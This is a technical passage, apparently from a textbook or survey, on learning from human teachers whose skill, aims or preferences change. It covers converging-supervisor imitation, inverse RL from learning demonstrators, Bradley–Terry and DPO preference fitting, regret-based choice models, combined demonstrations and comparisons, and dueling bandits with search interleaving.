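A changing teacher does less harm if her changes shrink over time. *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor* (Balakrishna, Thananjeyan et al., 2019) analyses this case, giving the example of a person who is still getting used to a robot's controls. It replaces the single expert $\pi^*$ with a sequence of supervisors $\psi_1, \psi_2, \dots, \psi_N$, where $\psi_i$ is the rule the teacher follows in round $i$. The loss is the squared distance between the learner's action and the supervisor's, averaged over the situations the learner reaches.

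The learner receives labels from $\psi_i$ in round $i$, but the analysis judges it in every round by the *last* supervisor, $\psi_N$. Let $\delta$ be the largest possible distance between two actions. Let $d_i$ be the average distance between what $\psi_i$ and $\psi_N$ would do in the situations of round $i$. Then

$$\text{Regret}_N(\psi_N) \;\le\; \text{Regret}_N(\psi_1,\dots,\psi_N) \;+\; 4\delta\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i.$$

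The first term on the right is the ordinary static regret, measured with the labels the teacher actually gave, and DAgger's no-regret guarantee covers it. The second term accounts for her changes. Replacing one supervisor's action with another's at distance $d$ changes a squared loss by at most $2\delta d$. The proof makes this replacement twice, once in the learner's loss and once in the comparison policy's loss, which gives $4\delta d$.

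In the steering example, $\delta = 2$. Suppose the teacher's distance from her final rule is at most $2/i$ in round $i$, so that she starts at the opposite extreme and settles quickly. Dividing the second term by the number of rounds gives an average penalty of about 2.9 after 20 rounds and 0.12 after 1,000. The penalty in any round is at most $\delta^2 = 4$, so the guarantee is weak at first and becomes useful only after many rounds. The table compares this teacher with one who settles more slowly and one who, as in the original example, switches sides for good after 60% of the rounds.

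| Rounds | Distance at most 2/i | Distance at most 2/√i | Switch after 60% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 9.6 |

For the late switch, the penalty is more than twice the largest possible loss, so the bound is useless. The bound is also useless for any other complete switch from one side to the other that comes more than a quarter of the way through. The actual loss after a late switch can also be high. If each round supplies one label, and the car starts by steering left and then always plays the mean of the labels so far, its average loss over the 20 rounds is 3.4 out of 4 when judged by the teacher's final rule. But if she switches after round 12 and keeps to the new rule until round 1,000, the penalty falls to 0.19, because much more of the teaching comes after the change.

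Whether the last supervisor is the right judge depends on why the teacher changed. A teacher who started as a novice would agree that her early labels were mistakes. But if the driver simply came to prefer the right-hand side, the car was doing what she wanted during the first 12 rounds, and this measure still counts those rounds as failures. Balakrishna and colleagues also prove a version for *dynamic regret*, which compares the learner in each round with the best policy for that round. This version has the same penalty, so it doesn't solve the problem of the late switch. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2019) had already used dynamic regret with a fixed expert, where the best policy varies only because the learner keeps reaching new situations.

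The theorem requires the supervisor to converge but not to improve, so a teacher who settles into a bad habit satisfies it. Balakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that good performance depends on also assuming that the supervisor's labels get better. The supervisor in their experiments was not a person but PETS, an algorithm that learns a model of how the robot moves and plans with it. The learner kept up with PETS well on simulated tasks and on a surgical robot. PETS is a convenient example of convergence because it keeps refining its model of a fixed task. Whether human teachers converge in the same way is an open question.

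### Inferring the aim behind the actions

Behaviour cloning copies everything a person does, including her mistakes. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function from her behaviour, and the engineer can then train a policy to score well on it. If the inference succeeds, the robot can pursue what a clumsy demonstrator was trying to achieve.

The usual model assumes that she picks better actions more often:

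$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses well. At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random. A Bayesian version starts with a list of candidate reward functions and a probability for each. After every action, the computer multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that she would take that action if that candidate were her true reward function, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

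The standard version of learning from demonstrations assumes that the demonstrator follows the same rule throughout. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) points out that this assumption fails for a person who is still discovering what she likes, because her choices change as she finds out. The paper also studies what an observer who knows she is learning can infer from her choices. Surprisingly, they sometimes reveal more about her preferences than the choices of someone who has finished learning would.

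Their simplest example has two buttons. One usually delivers an apple and the other a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ the machine swaps the fruit. The observer wants to know which fruit the person prefers. Suppose her favourite is worth 1, the other fruit −1, and $\beta = 1$. If she already understands the machine, she presses the button for her favourite with probability 0.88 if the machine never swaps, 0.60 if $\epsilon = 0.4$, and 0.50 if $\epsilon = 0.5$. In the last case both buttons are equally good, so the observer can't infer her preference from her choices.

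A learner's first press is a guess, so it also reveals nothing. But if it brings her favourite fruit, she presses the same button again with probability 0.73, and if it brings the other fruit, with probability 0.27. These probabilities don't depend on $\epsilon$, so an observer who sees both the fruit and her next press can learn about her taste from how she reacts, even when the buttons make no difference. When the machine is reliable, a person who already understands it is more informative than the learner.

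Giles and Chan found a similar pattern in a simulated five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions. The learner was more informative when choices were noisy ($\beta = 2$) and less informative when they were reliable ($\beta = 10$). When they had an observer wrongly treat a learner as a fixed demonstrator, the true reward function's probability barely rose above the 4% that every reward function started with, even after 181 demonstrations. Treating a fixed demonstrator as a learner was about as harmful.

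An observer who knew the demonstrator was learning, but had one detail of the learning process wrong, usually did much better. In one case the true reward function reached at least 20% across a wide range of wrong settings. The early demonstrations misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording starts. All these demonstrators were simple programs with a fixed reward function, so the results do not show how well such models fit people.

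*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) first considers what an observer can infer about a person when all they know is that her average regret tends to zero. In general, the observer can recover only her best action. Someone who always picks the first option may love it and hate the rest, or may like them all equally, and her behaviour doesn't reveal which. To find the best action, it is enough to assume that she likes her latest action most. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total regret from following this rule is at most 1 more than her own. Copying only the latest action is nearly the opposite of DAgger, which trains on all the data it has collected.

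An observer can infer more about the person's rewards if her choices converge to the noisy rule above, because how often she picks a worse option indicates how much worse it is. If she ends up choosing three options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the first is worth $\log(0.7/0.2) \approx 1.25$ more to her than the second. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the estimate from this calculation, applied to all her choices so far, approaches her true reward function if she learns fast enough and never stops trying all the options. Like Giles and Chan, they assume that the true reward function stays fixed.

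### Changed skill or changed aims

In these models, only the demonstrator's knowledge of the task and her ability to carry it out change. Even her early attempts are useful evidence about her reward function once the observer allows for her inexperience. If her aims change, however, no single reward function explains both the old and new demonstrations, and fitting one produces a compromise, much as squared loss does with actions. *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards* (2026) addresses this harder case.

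A method designed for demonstrators of uneven skill can fail when their aims change. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) assumes that all demonstrations are imperfect attempts at one underlying policy. Its method, Counter-BC, lets the learner replace each recorded action with any other within a certain radius, and favours policies that explain the whole dataset simply. Sagheb and Losey state that the method suits teachers who share an intent, such as a group of novices all trying to hit the same air-hockey puck. It does not suit the driver who switched sides. They recommend a radius between 0.2 and 0.5, and no steering angle is that close to both −1 and +1. With a radius of 1, the only angle close enough to both is 0, which steers straight at the obstacle.

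The 20 steering labels alone can't tell an engineer which kind of change took place. The driver may have noticed that the left side is slippery, or she may have come to care more about the cyclists who use it. Other data could help to separate the two:

- **Comparisons of the same recordings.** Before and after the change, the engineer shows her the same two recordings of other people driving and asks which is better. Judging a recording takes no steering skill, so if her answer reverses, better steering can't be the reason. New knowledge still can, so the engineer should tell her about the slippery surface on both occasions.
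- **Both manoeuvres on request.** If she could already pass smoothly on the right in the first week when someone asked her to, she wasn't avoiding that side for lack of skill.
- **Several measures of the result.** A driver who becomes more skilful can be both faster and safer. A driver whose aims have changed will often give up one for the other, for example by driving more slowly to leave cyclists more room.
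- **What happened after each action.** A learner's behaviour should change in response to outcomes, as it does in the apple and banana example. If she switched sides just after the car skidded, she probably learned something.

None of these kinds of data is conclusive alone, because a driver can become more skilful and change her aims in the same week, and a skid may also change how much she cares about safety. The first two kinds are the most useful because they hold either the driving or the request constant. The engineer has to collect them from the start, though, because nobody can go back later and ask the driver what she would have preferred in the first week.

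### How consistent human corrections are

A person whose skill and aims stay the same can still give different labels if the engineer changes the method for giving them. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, asked ten students to teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations by remote control. They then gave 40 more, and also labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts afterwards by watching them at half speed and marking the right movement with a mouse. The policies trained only on remote-control demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those that used the labels.

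Part of the gap may arise because the robot's failures called for more complicated movements. But the researchers also found a direct sign of inconsistency when they asked five of the students to perform the task by remote control and then reproduce their own movements in the labelling program. The correlation between the two was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending and retracting the arm. The students were trying to repeat themselves, so the difference can't be explained by a new aim or a new skill.

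The form of such inconsistency determines whether it does lasting damage. In a simulation, Laskey and colleagues replaced labels with random ones 30% of the time, and the learner still matched its supervisor once it had enough data. Unlike these random errors, a consistent difference between two ways of labelling does not cancel out. If an engineer moves from remote control to mouse labels halfway through, the later labels may therefore look as if they came from a new teacher.

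One response is to rely on corrections only as far as they agree. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a robot model that proposes movements and a person who takes over when a proposal is poor. A second model learns to predict the person's correction to each joint and how much those corrections vary. Reinforcement learning then improves the robot's movements by trial and error, with a penalty for departing from the predicted correction. For each joint, the penalty is the squared departure divided by the variance of the corrections, so the robot has more freedom where the person is less consistent. On a phone-charging task, the spread of the corrections differed about threefold between the joints of one arm, so the weight of the penalty differed roughly ninefold.

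BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time on average over three real tasks and one simulated task. Two other methods with the same amount of robot data reached 57.5% and 42.1%. A version of BEE that trained directly on the raw corrections did much worse at hanging up a bag of snacks, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that the raw corrections were too inconsistent to imitate.

BEE measures how much corrections vary but not when they changed. The 20 steering labels have a standard deviation of 0.98, and it would be about 1 if the driver had picked a side at random each time. In both cases BEE would loosen the penalty and let the task reward determine the steering. That should keep the car away from the obstacle, but a reward for getting past it is the same on either side, so the car could still pass on the left.

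## Fitting a reward function to pairwise comparisons

People who can't perform a task well, or who perform it differently each time, can often tell which of two attempts is better. Preference-based reinforcement learning relies on this ability. The policy makes attempts, a person compares them in pairs, and the computer fits a reward function to her answers. The policy then trains on that reward function, so a few hundred answers can shape far more behaviour than anyone could watch.

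### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the method to deep neural networks and to much harder tasks than before. Their system has two networks, a policy and an estimate $\hat r$ of the person's reward function. The loop works as follows:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it by trial and error so that it earns more of the predicted reward $\hat r$.
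2. The computer picks pairs of short clips from this behaviour.
3. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says that she can't compare them, in which case the pair is dropped.
4. Supervised learning refits $\hat r$ to all the comparisons so far.
5. The policy continues training on the new $\hat r$, and its new behaviour supplies the next pairs.

In practice these steps run at the same time. To choose informative pairs, the researchers trained several reward networks on different random samples of the answers and asked people about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

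### From answers to scores

Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores to answers, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If $A$ has the score $r(A)$ and $B$ the score $r(B)$, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A polite email that scores 3 beats a curt one that scores −1 about 98% of the time. If the scores are half a point apart, the higher-scoring email wins about 62% of the time. The formula can also be inverted to get score differences from win rates. If $A$ wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with $B$, then $A$'s score minus $B$'s is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Elo ratings in chess predict the results of games in much the same way.

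The score of a clip is the sum of the rewards at each of its steps. To fit $\hat r$, the computer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{i}\log \sigma\big(\hat r(\text{winner}_i)-\hat r(\text{loser}_i)\big).$$

This is the log loss from behaviour cloning, applied to the person's answers instead of her actions. Minimising it gives the *maximum likelihood* estimate, the reward function under which the recorded answers are most probable.

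Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. This is harmless when the assistant chooses between two drafts, but it can matter when attempts vary in length. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a robot that loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to the reward for each step means the robot gains a point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. If all the clips have the same length, comparisons cannot distinguish between these two reward functions.

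### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them one or two sentences about each task, and asked them to compare clips of one to two seconds. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. On eight simulated robot tasks, the policy trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The policy learned a good deal on most and did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the racing game Enduro, but it failed to complete the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, by answering 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

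To allow for careless answers, the model includes a 10% chance that a person responds at random. The probability that $A$ wins is then $0.9\,\sigma(r(A)-r(B)) + 0.05$, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95 however large the difference in reward is. The 10% rate does not change over time.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy often did badly. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. They attributed this to the "nonstationarity of the occupancy distribution", meaning that the learner reaches different situations as it improves, so the result isn't evidence that preferences change. Early clips show clumsy play, so $\hat r$ is unreliable for the skilled play that comes later. Cloned policies fail for a similar reason when they leave the situations the expert visited. The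 remedy, as in DAgger, is to collect new labels on what the learner does now.

A computer program supplied the answers in this test by comparing the true rewards of the two clips, so the preferences could not have changed. The test is a good reason to keep asking questions during training, but it is not evidence of preference drift. If anything, asking throughout training makes drift more of a concern, because the person's preferences have to stay the same for longer. Christiano and colleagues also asked fewer questions as training went on, at roughly half the rate after twice as many steps, so answers from early training carry more weight than that period's share of the training time would suggest.

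### Language models and automatic checkers

For a language model, an attempt is usually a single reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. Engineers first train the model on good replies, then collect comparisons and fit a reward function, and finally use reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

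The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this last stage. This keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward function is accurate. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further.

ChatGPT and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow learned from comparisons in this way. Since then, verifiers, programs that check whether an answer is correct, have taken over part of the work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on mathematics and programming now uses them heavily. Human feedback remains important where a reliable verifier is hard to build, as in customer service, teaching and safety-critical decisions. Unlike the correctness of a proof, people's idea of a helpful tone can change within a year,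 so the assumption that preferences stay fixed matters most in these tasks.

Most of these comparisons are still between single replies. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues write in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) that, to their knowledge, training on comparisons of whole conversations is not yet widespread.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward network or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derive it in four steps:

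1. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises the objective above is
$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$
where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives
$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$
3. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$, which would be very expensive to compute, is the same for both and cancels.
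4. What remains of the reward is $\hat r_\theta=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and both probabilities are those of the same reply to the same prompt. The computer puts this into the earlier loss and adjusts the policy directly by minimising
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\sum_i\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(\text{winner}_i)-\hat r_\theta(\text{loser}_i)\big).$$

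DPO did at least as well as existing methods in tests on sentiment control, summarization and short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It is also much simpler to run, because training amounts to one round of supervised learning.

DPO removes the reward network but keeps the reward function implicitly in the policy, as $\hat r_\theta$. Rafailov and colleagues assume a static dataset in which one hidden reward function generated every preference. As in the older method, that function depends on the prompt and the reply but not on the date.

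### What the likelihood assumes

Both losses add up one term per comparison, and every term uses the same reward function, even if the answers came from several people or from one person over several months. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, which is correct only if each answer is independent of the others once the reward function is known. The choices in the snack experiment were not independent in this way, because participants repeated recent choices more often than old ones. If a user repeats an answer partly out of habit, ten answers contain less information than ten independent ones would, and the fit looks more certain than it is.

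The fitting procedure ignores the date of each comparison, so shuffling the comparisons doesn't change the result, just as in behaviour cloning. A change in preferences therefore looks like noise, which is why Son and colleagues propose a version of DPO that gives old answers less weight. Engineers usually respond to noisy data by collecting more answers or finding better annotators, but neither helps if each answer was correct when it was given.

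### Fitting the running example

The user of the writing assistant picked the longer draft 48 times in her first 60 comparisons and 8 times in her last 40. The drafts differ only in length, so fitting the reward function requires estimating only one number, the score of a longer draft minus that of a shorter one. The table gives this number for each period and shows how well the fit to all 100 answers predicts the answers in each period.

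| Comparisons | Share won by the longer draft | Score difference | Average loss of the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 | 0.80 | +1.39 | 0.63 |
| Last 40 | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.77 |
| All 100 | 0.56 | +0.24 | 0.69 |

The pooled fit indicates a weak preference for long drafts, but the user now strongly dislikes them. Its overall loss is 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing at random, and it does clearly worse than guessing on the last 40 answers. The user cared about length equally strongly in both periods, and a fit to either period alone would have a loss of only 0.50. An engineer who looked only at the overall loss would probably conclude that she hardly cares about length.

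Assuming that 10% of answers are random, as in the 2017 experiments, moves the pooled difference only from +0.24 to +0.27. More data in the same proportions makes the problem worse. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.20, so the engineer can't rule out a true difference of zero. With 1,000, it falls to 0.06, and the wrong sign becomes statistically significant. If the user keeps her new taste and the assistant keeps asking, the pooled difference reaches zero after 20 more answers, but reaches −1 only after about 420.

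DPO reaches the same compromise. It weights each answer by the probability that the current fit assigns to the opposite answer. At a difference of +0.24, each of the 44 answers favouring the shorter draft has a weight of 0.56, and each of the 56 favouring the longer one has a weight of 0.44. The total weights on the two sides are equal, so training stops there.

This weak preference for long drafts can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose the reference model writes long and short drafts equally often. By the formula in step 1, the trained assistant writes $e^{0.24/\beta}$ long drafts for every short one. With $\beta = 1$, 56% of its drafts are long, and with $\beta = 0.1$, 92% are. If the engineer had fitted the reward function to only the last 40 answers, the assistant would almost never write a long draft at $\beta = 0.1$.

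### Total reward or regret

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't determine what a clip's score should be. Christiano and colleagues add up the rewards within the clip, which researchers call its *partial return*. Knox and colleagues argue that people look instead at how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour, the clip's *regret*. (This is a property of one clip, unlike the static regret of online learning.) When actions have predictable results,

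$$\text{regret}(\text{clip}) = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that is still available from situation $s$. The chance of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is then $\sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)$.

Suppose a robot loses a point for every step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the total-reward model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first. The two models also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket brings a high total reward, but it was still a poor decision if the average ticket loses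 money.

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 answers from 50 participants about a delivery van on a grid of streets. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and participants learned the rules and point values before answering. The average loss was 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. The geometric mean of the probabilities that each model gave to the participants' actual answers was 0.54 for the total-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. The regret model is better, but neither predicts individual answers well.

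The difference had larger effects on the policies. When trained on few answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. With many answers, both models did well, but the total-reward model did so only because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs to help it. Without that batch, its policy did worse than driving at random.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why methods based on total reward work so well even if people judge by regret. A network that fits regret-based answers learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one. Used as a reward function, this quantity leads to the same optimal policies as the true reward, provided that the best action in every situation scores exactly zero. It is also easy to learn from, because the penalty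 for a poor action comes immediately. If estimation errors put the best action's score above or below zero, the policy can go wrong, for instance by looping to collect a small spurious reward.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues) avoids this detour. In a standard version of reinforcement learning that rewards some randomness, how far an action falls short of the best is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the optimal policy. Substituting that logarithm into the regret model gives a loss much like DPO's, but with a sum over all the steps of a clip. On simulated robot tasks, the method matched earlier ones based on reinforcement learning and ran 1.6 times as fast. A program that judged by regret gave the answers in those tests, so the results don't show how people judge. The method also assumes one fixed reward function behind all the answers,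 though it never computes that function.

The dispute is still open. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two, in which people take later rewards into account but need to know less about how the environment works. The two models make practically the same predictions for finished replies to a single prompt, as in the running example, but the choice between them matters when people judge unfinished work. Kim and colleagues argue that someone comparing two incomplete solutions to a mathematics problem imagines how each will continue, and can reverse her answer if she becomes more pessimistic about one of them. Their regret-based training method consistently improved results on mathematics benchmarks and human preference data.

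### When a wrong choice model looks like a change of mind

When a person's preference between two clips reverses, it can look like a change in what they want, even if only their beliefs have changed. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that should reach a treasure on a grid quickly and loses a point per step. In clip A, the robot takes one step to the left edge. In clip B, it takes two steps toward the treasure. A person who wants the robot to reach the treasure quickly will prefer A if they believe that the robot will leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, next to the treasure, but will prefer B if they believe that the left edge is a dead end.

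Suppose one person holds the first belief in January and discovers her mistake in February, so her answers to the same question reverse. The total-reward model predicts that she will choose A with probability 0.73 in both months, because A's total reward is one point higher. No fixed reward function for the steps shown can explain both sets of answers. Her preferences over the clips changed while her reward function stayed the same, so an engineer who trusted the model would wrongly conclude that her goal had changed.

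The regret model has a different problem with her January answers. It assumes that people know how the environment works, so a system that knows about the dead end would infer that she sees something valuable at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy's alternative is to score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

$$\sum_t r_t + V(\text{end}),$$

where $V$ is the future reward that the person herself expects, rightly or wrongly. They prove that, under certain conditions, a reward function $r$ that explains her choices together with some $V$ also captures her actual goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same score in a Bradley–Terry model.

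In the treasure example, suppose she rates the end of clip A 2 points higher than the end of clip B in January and 4 points lower in February. With A's one-point advantage in reward, the probability that she chooses A falls from $\sigma(3) = 0.95$ to $\sigma(-3) = 0.05$ without any change in $r$. An engineer could fit both months by letting $V$ depend on the date and keeping $r$ fixed. But a flexible $V$ can also absorb a real change in what she wants from the final situation, so the engineer still needs to ask her what she expects to happen next.

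Changing the questionnaire can have a similar effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught every participant the same reward function and then tried to influence how they used it. Some saw each clip's total reward or regret on the screen while they answered, and others learned to calculate one of the two. In both experiments, the answers moved significantly towards the intended model. Rewording the question also had an effect, but it was significant only in some conditions. Training people to use total reward carried over to a new game, but training them to use regret did not, possibly because it was too tiring.

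If a company retrains its annotators halfway through a project, their answers may shift. The fitted reward function could also change from month to month even if an annotator keeps following the same rule, because the pairs of clips change as the learner improves, and a wrong model of how people choose makes larger errors on some pairs than on others. The engineer can check for this by repeating a fixed set of pairs with the same instructions.

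### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

Demonstrations and comparisons have different strengths, and *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) combines them in a method called DemPref. The method describes each stretch of behaviour $\xi$ by a list of features $\Phi(\xi)$, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum $w\cdot\Phi(\xi)$, and estimates the weights $w$.

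DemPref first uses the demonstrations to work out which weights are plausible:

$$P(w \mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta^D\sum_i w\cdot\Phi(\xi_i)\Big).$$

The computer then generates pairs of attempts that should narrow down the weights $w$ as much as possible, and uses a Bradley–Terry model to update the probabilities after each answer. Demonstrations and comparisons share the same $w$ but can have different error rates, $\beta^D$ and $\beta^R$.

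*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a later paper on DemPref, explains that demonstrations and comparisons work well together because a demonstration gives a broad but imprecise idea of what the person wants, and a comparison can settle one specific doubt. According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), it is most efficient to start with demonstrations and then move on to comparisons. In a study with 15 participants and a real robot arm, people rated the arm as better at learning what they wanted when it used DemPref than when it learned from demonstrations alone.

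The shared $w$ is an additional assumption, and it can fail even if nobody's preferences change. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people did not want a self-driving car to drive as aggressively as they drive themselves. These people's demonstrations and comparisons reflect two different reward functions.

Collecting demonstrations first, which is the efficient order, also means that they are always the oldest data. Suppose the writing assistant assumes that the user likes either long emails or short ones, and that she follows her taste 80% of the time. Her demonstrations are ten emails written before her taste changed, eight of them long, which put the odds that she likes long emails at $4^{8-2}$, or 4,096 to 1. If she picks the shorter draft in eight of ten comparisons after the change, the odds only return to even. An engineer can't tell from these data alone whether she changed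 her mind or writes longer emails than she wants the assistant to write.

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, fit one reward function to both kinds of data at the same time with a method they call LEOPARD. It treats each comparison as a ranking of two items, and it ranks every good demonstration above everything the learner does. The chance that an item comes out on top of those ranked below it is

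$$\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}+\sum_{k\,\text{below}\,i}e^{\beta R(\tau_k)}},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula when there is only one item below. Demonstrations of bad behaviour go below everything the learner does, so the method can use those too.

In four simulated tasks, LEOPARD beat a method that used demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, as well as another method that combined the two. In two of the tasks, though, good demonstrations alone worked better than any mixture. A computer program generated all the demonstrations and comparisons from a single reward function, so the assumption that they agree was true by design.

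The ranking of demonstrations is a particular weakness when a user's taste changes. Brown and colleagues rank demonstrations above the learner's future behaviour as well as its current behaviour, so the user's old long emails would rank above every short draft the assistant writes later, including drafts she now prefers. Her new comparisons would favour short drafts, but each new short draft would also add a ranking that favours the old emails.

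## Choosing between options by repeated duels

A reward function can score drafts that nobody has compared, which is essential when the assistant could write countless replies. An engineer with only a few options doesn't need one. Suppose the company behind the writing assistant has three finished writing styles, A, B and C, and wants to know which one its users prefer. The assistant shows a user two versions of a reply in different styles, she sends the one she prefers, and the company counts the wins. A user who sees a poor style gets a worse draft, so the company wants to settle on the best style quickly and show the others as rarely as it can.

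In a *dueling bandit* problem, the learner picks two options per round and sees only which one wins. In the ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, a gambler repeatedly chooses among machines with unknown payouts and sees how much each pull pays. Yue, Broder and colleagues introduced the dueling version in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* for cases such as the taste of food or the quality of search results, where people compare two options more reliably than they score one. At the same time, Yue and Joachims's *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* studied a version for tuning search engines, whose settings can vary continuously.

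If comparisons did no harm, for instance because paid annotators made them all before launch, the company could compare every pair equally often. A dueling bandit is better when the learner has to choose well while still learning.

### The matrix of win probabilities and the cost of a duel

Let $K$ be the number of options and $p_{ij}$ the probability that option $i$ beats option $j$. Then $p_{ji} = 1 - p_{ij}$, and an option beats itself half the time. For the three writing styles, suppose the probabilities that the style in the row beats the style in the column are:

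| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The learner doesn't know these numbers. Style A beats each of the others more than half the time, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*. If the Condorcet winner is option 1 and $\Delta_k = p_{1k} - \tfrac12$ is its margin over option $k$, the usual regret for a round in which options $i$ and $j$ meet is

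$$r_t = \frac{\Delta_i + \Delta_j}{2}.$$

A duel between B and C adds 0.1 to the regret, and one between A and B adds 0.05. Only a duel of A against itself, which in practice means showing A alone, adds nothing. The sum over $T$ rounds, $R_T$, is a form of static regret because it compares every round with the same option.

Yue and colleagues also define a *weak regret*, which counts only the better of the two options, so a duel between A and B adds no regret. This definition suits the writing assistant if seeing a second draft does the user no harm. The usual definition fits better when the user has to use both options, as in a search page that mixes results from two sources.

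### Duels in a search engine

Such a mixed page lets a company run duels without asking anyone a question. The technique is called *interleaving*, and *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the holiday-rental company Airbnb uses it. Two ranking programs answer the same search, and a coin toss decides which goes first. The system then repeatedly takes the next unused listing from each. Two different listings appear one after the other as a competing pair, but if both programs offer the same listing, it appears once and counts for neither. For example, if the first program returns a, b, c, d, e and the second returns b, c, a, f, g, the user may see a, b, c, d, f. Booking a or d is then a win for the first program, and booking b or f is a win for the second.

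Airbnb's engineers have run over a hundred interleaving experiments. They could check 29 of them against an ordinary A/B test, in which some users see only one program's results and the rest see only the other's. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.6. Interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the traffic. When the engineers tested a ranker that moved a random listing to the top, interleaving detected the harm with one day's data from a fraction of users, while the A/B test took weeks.

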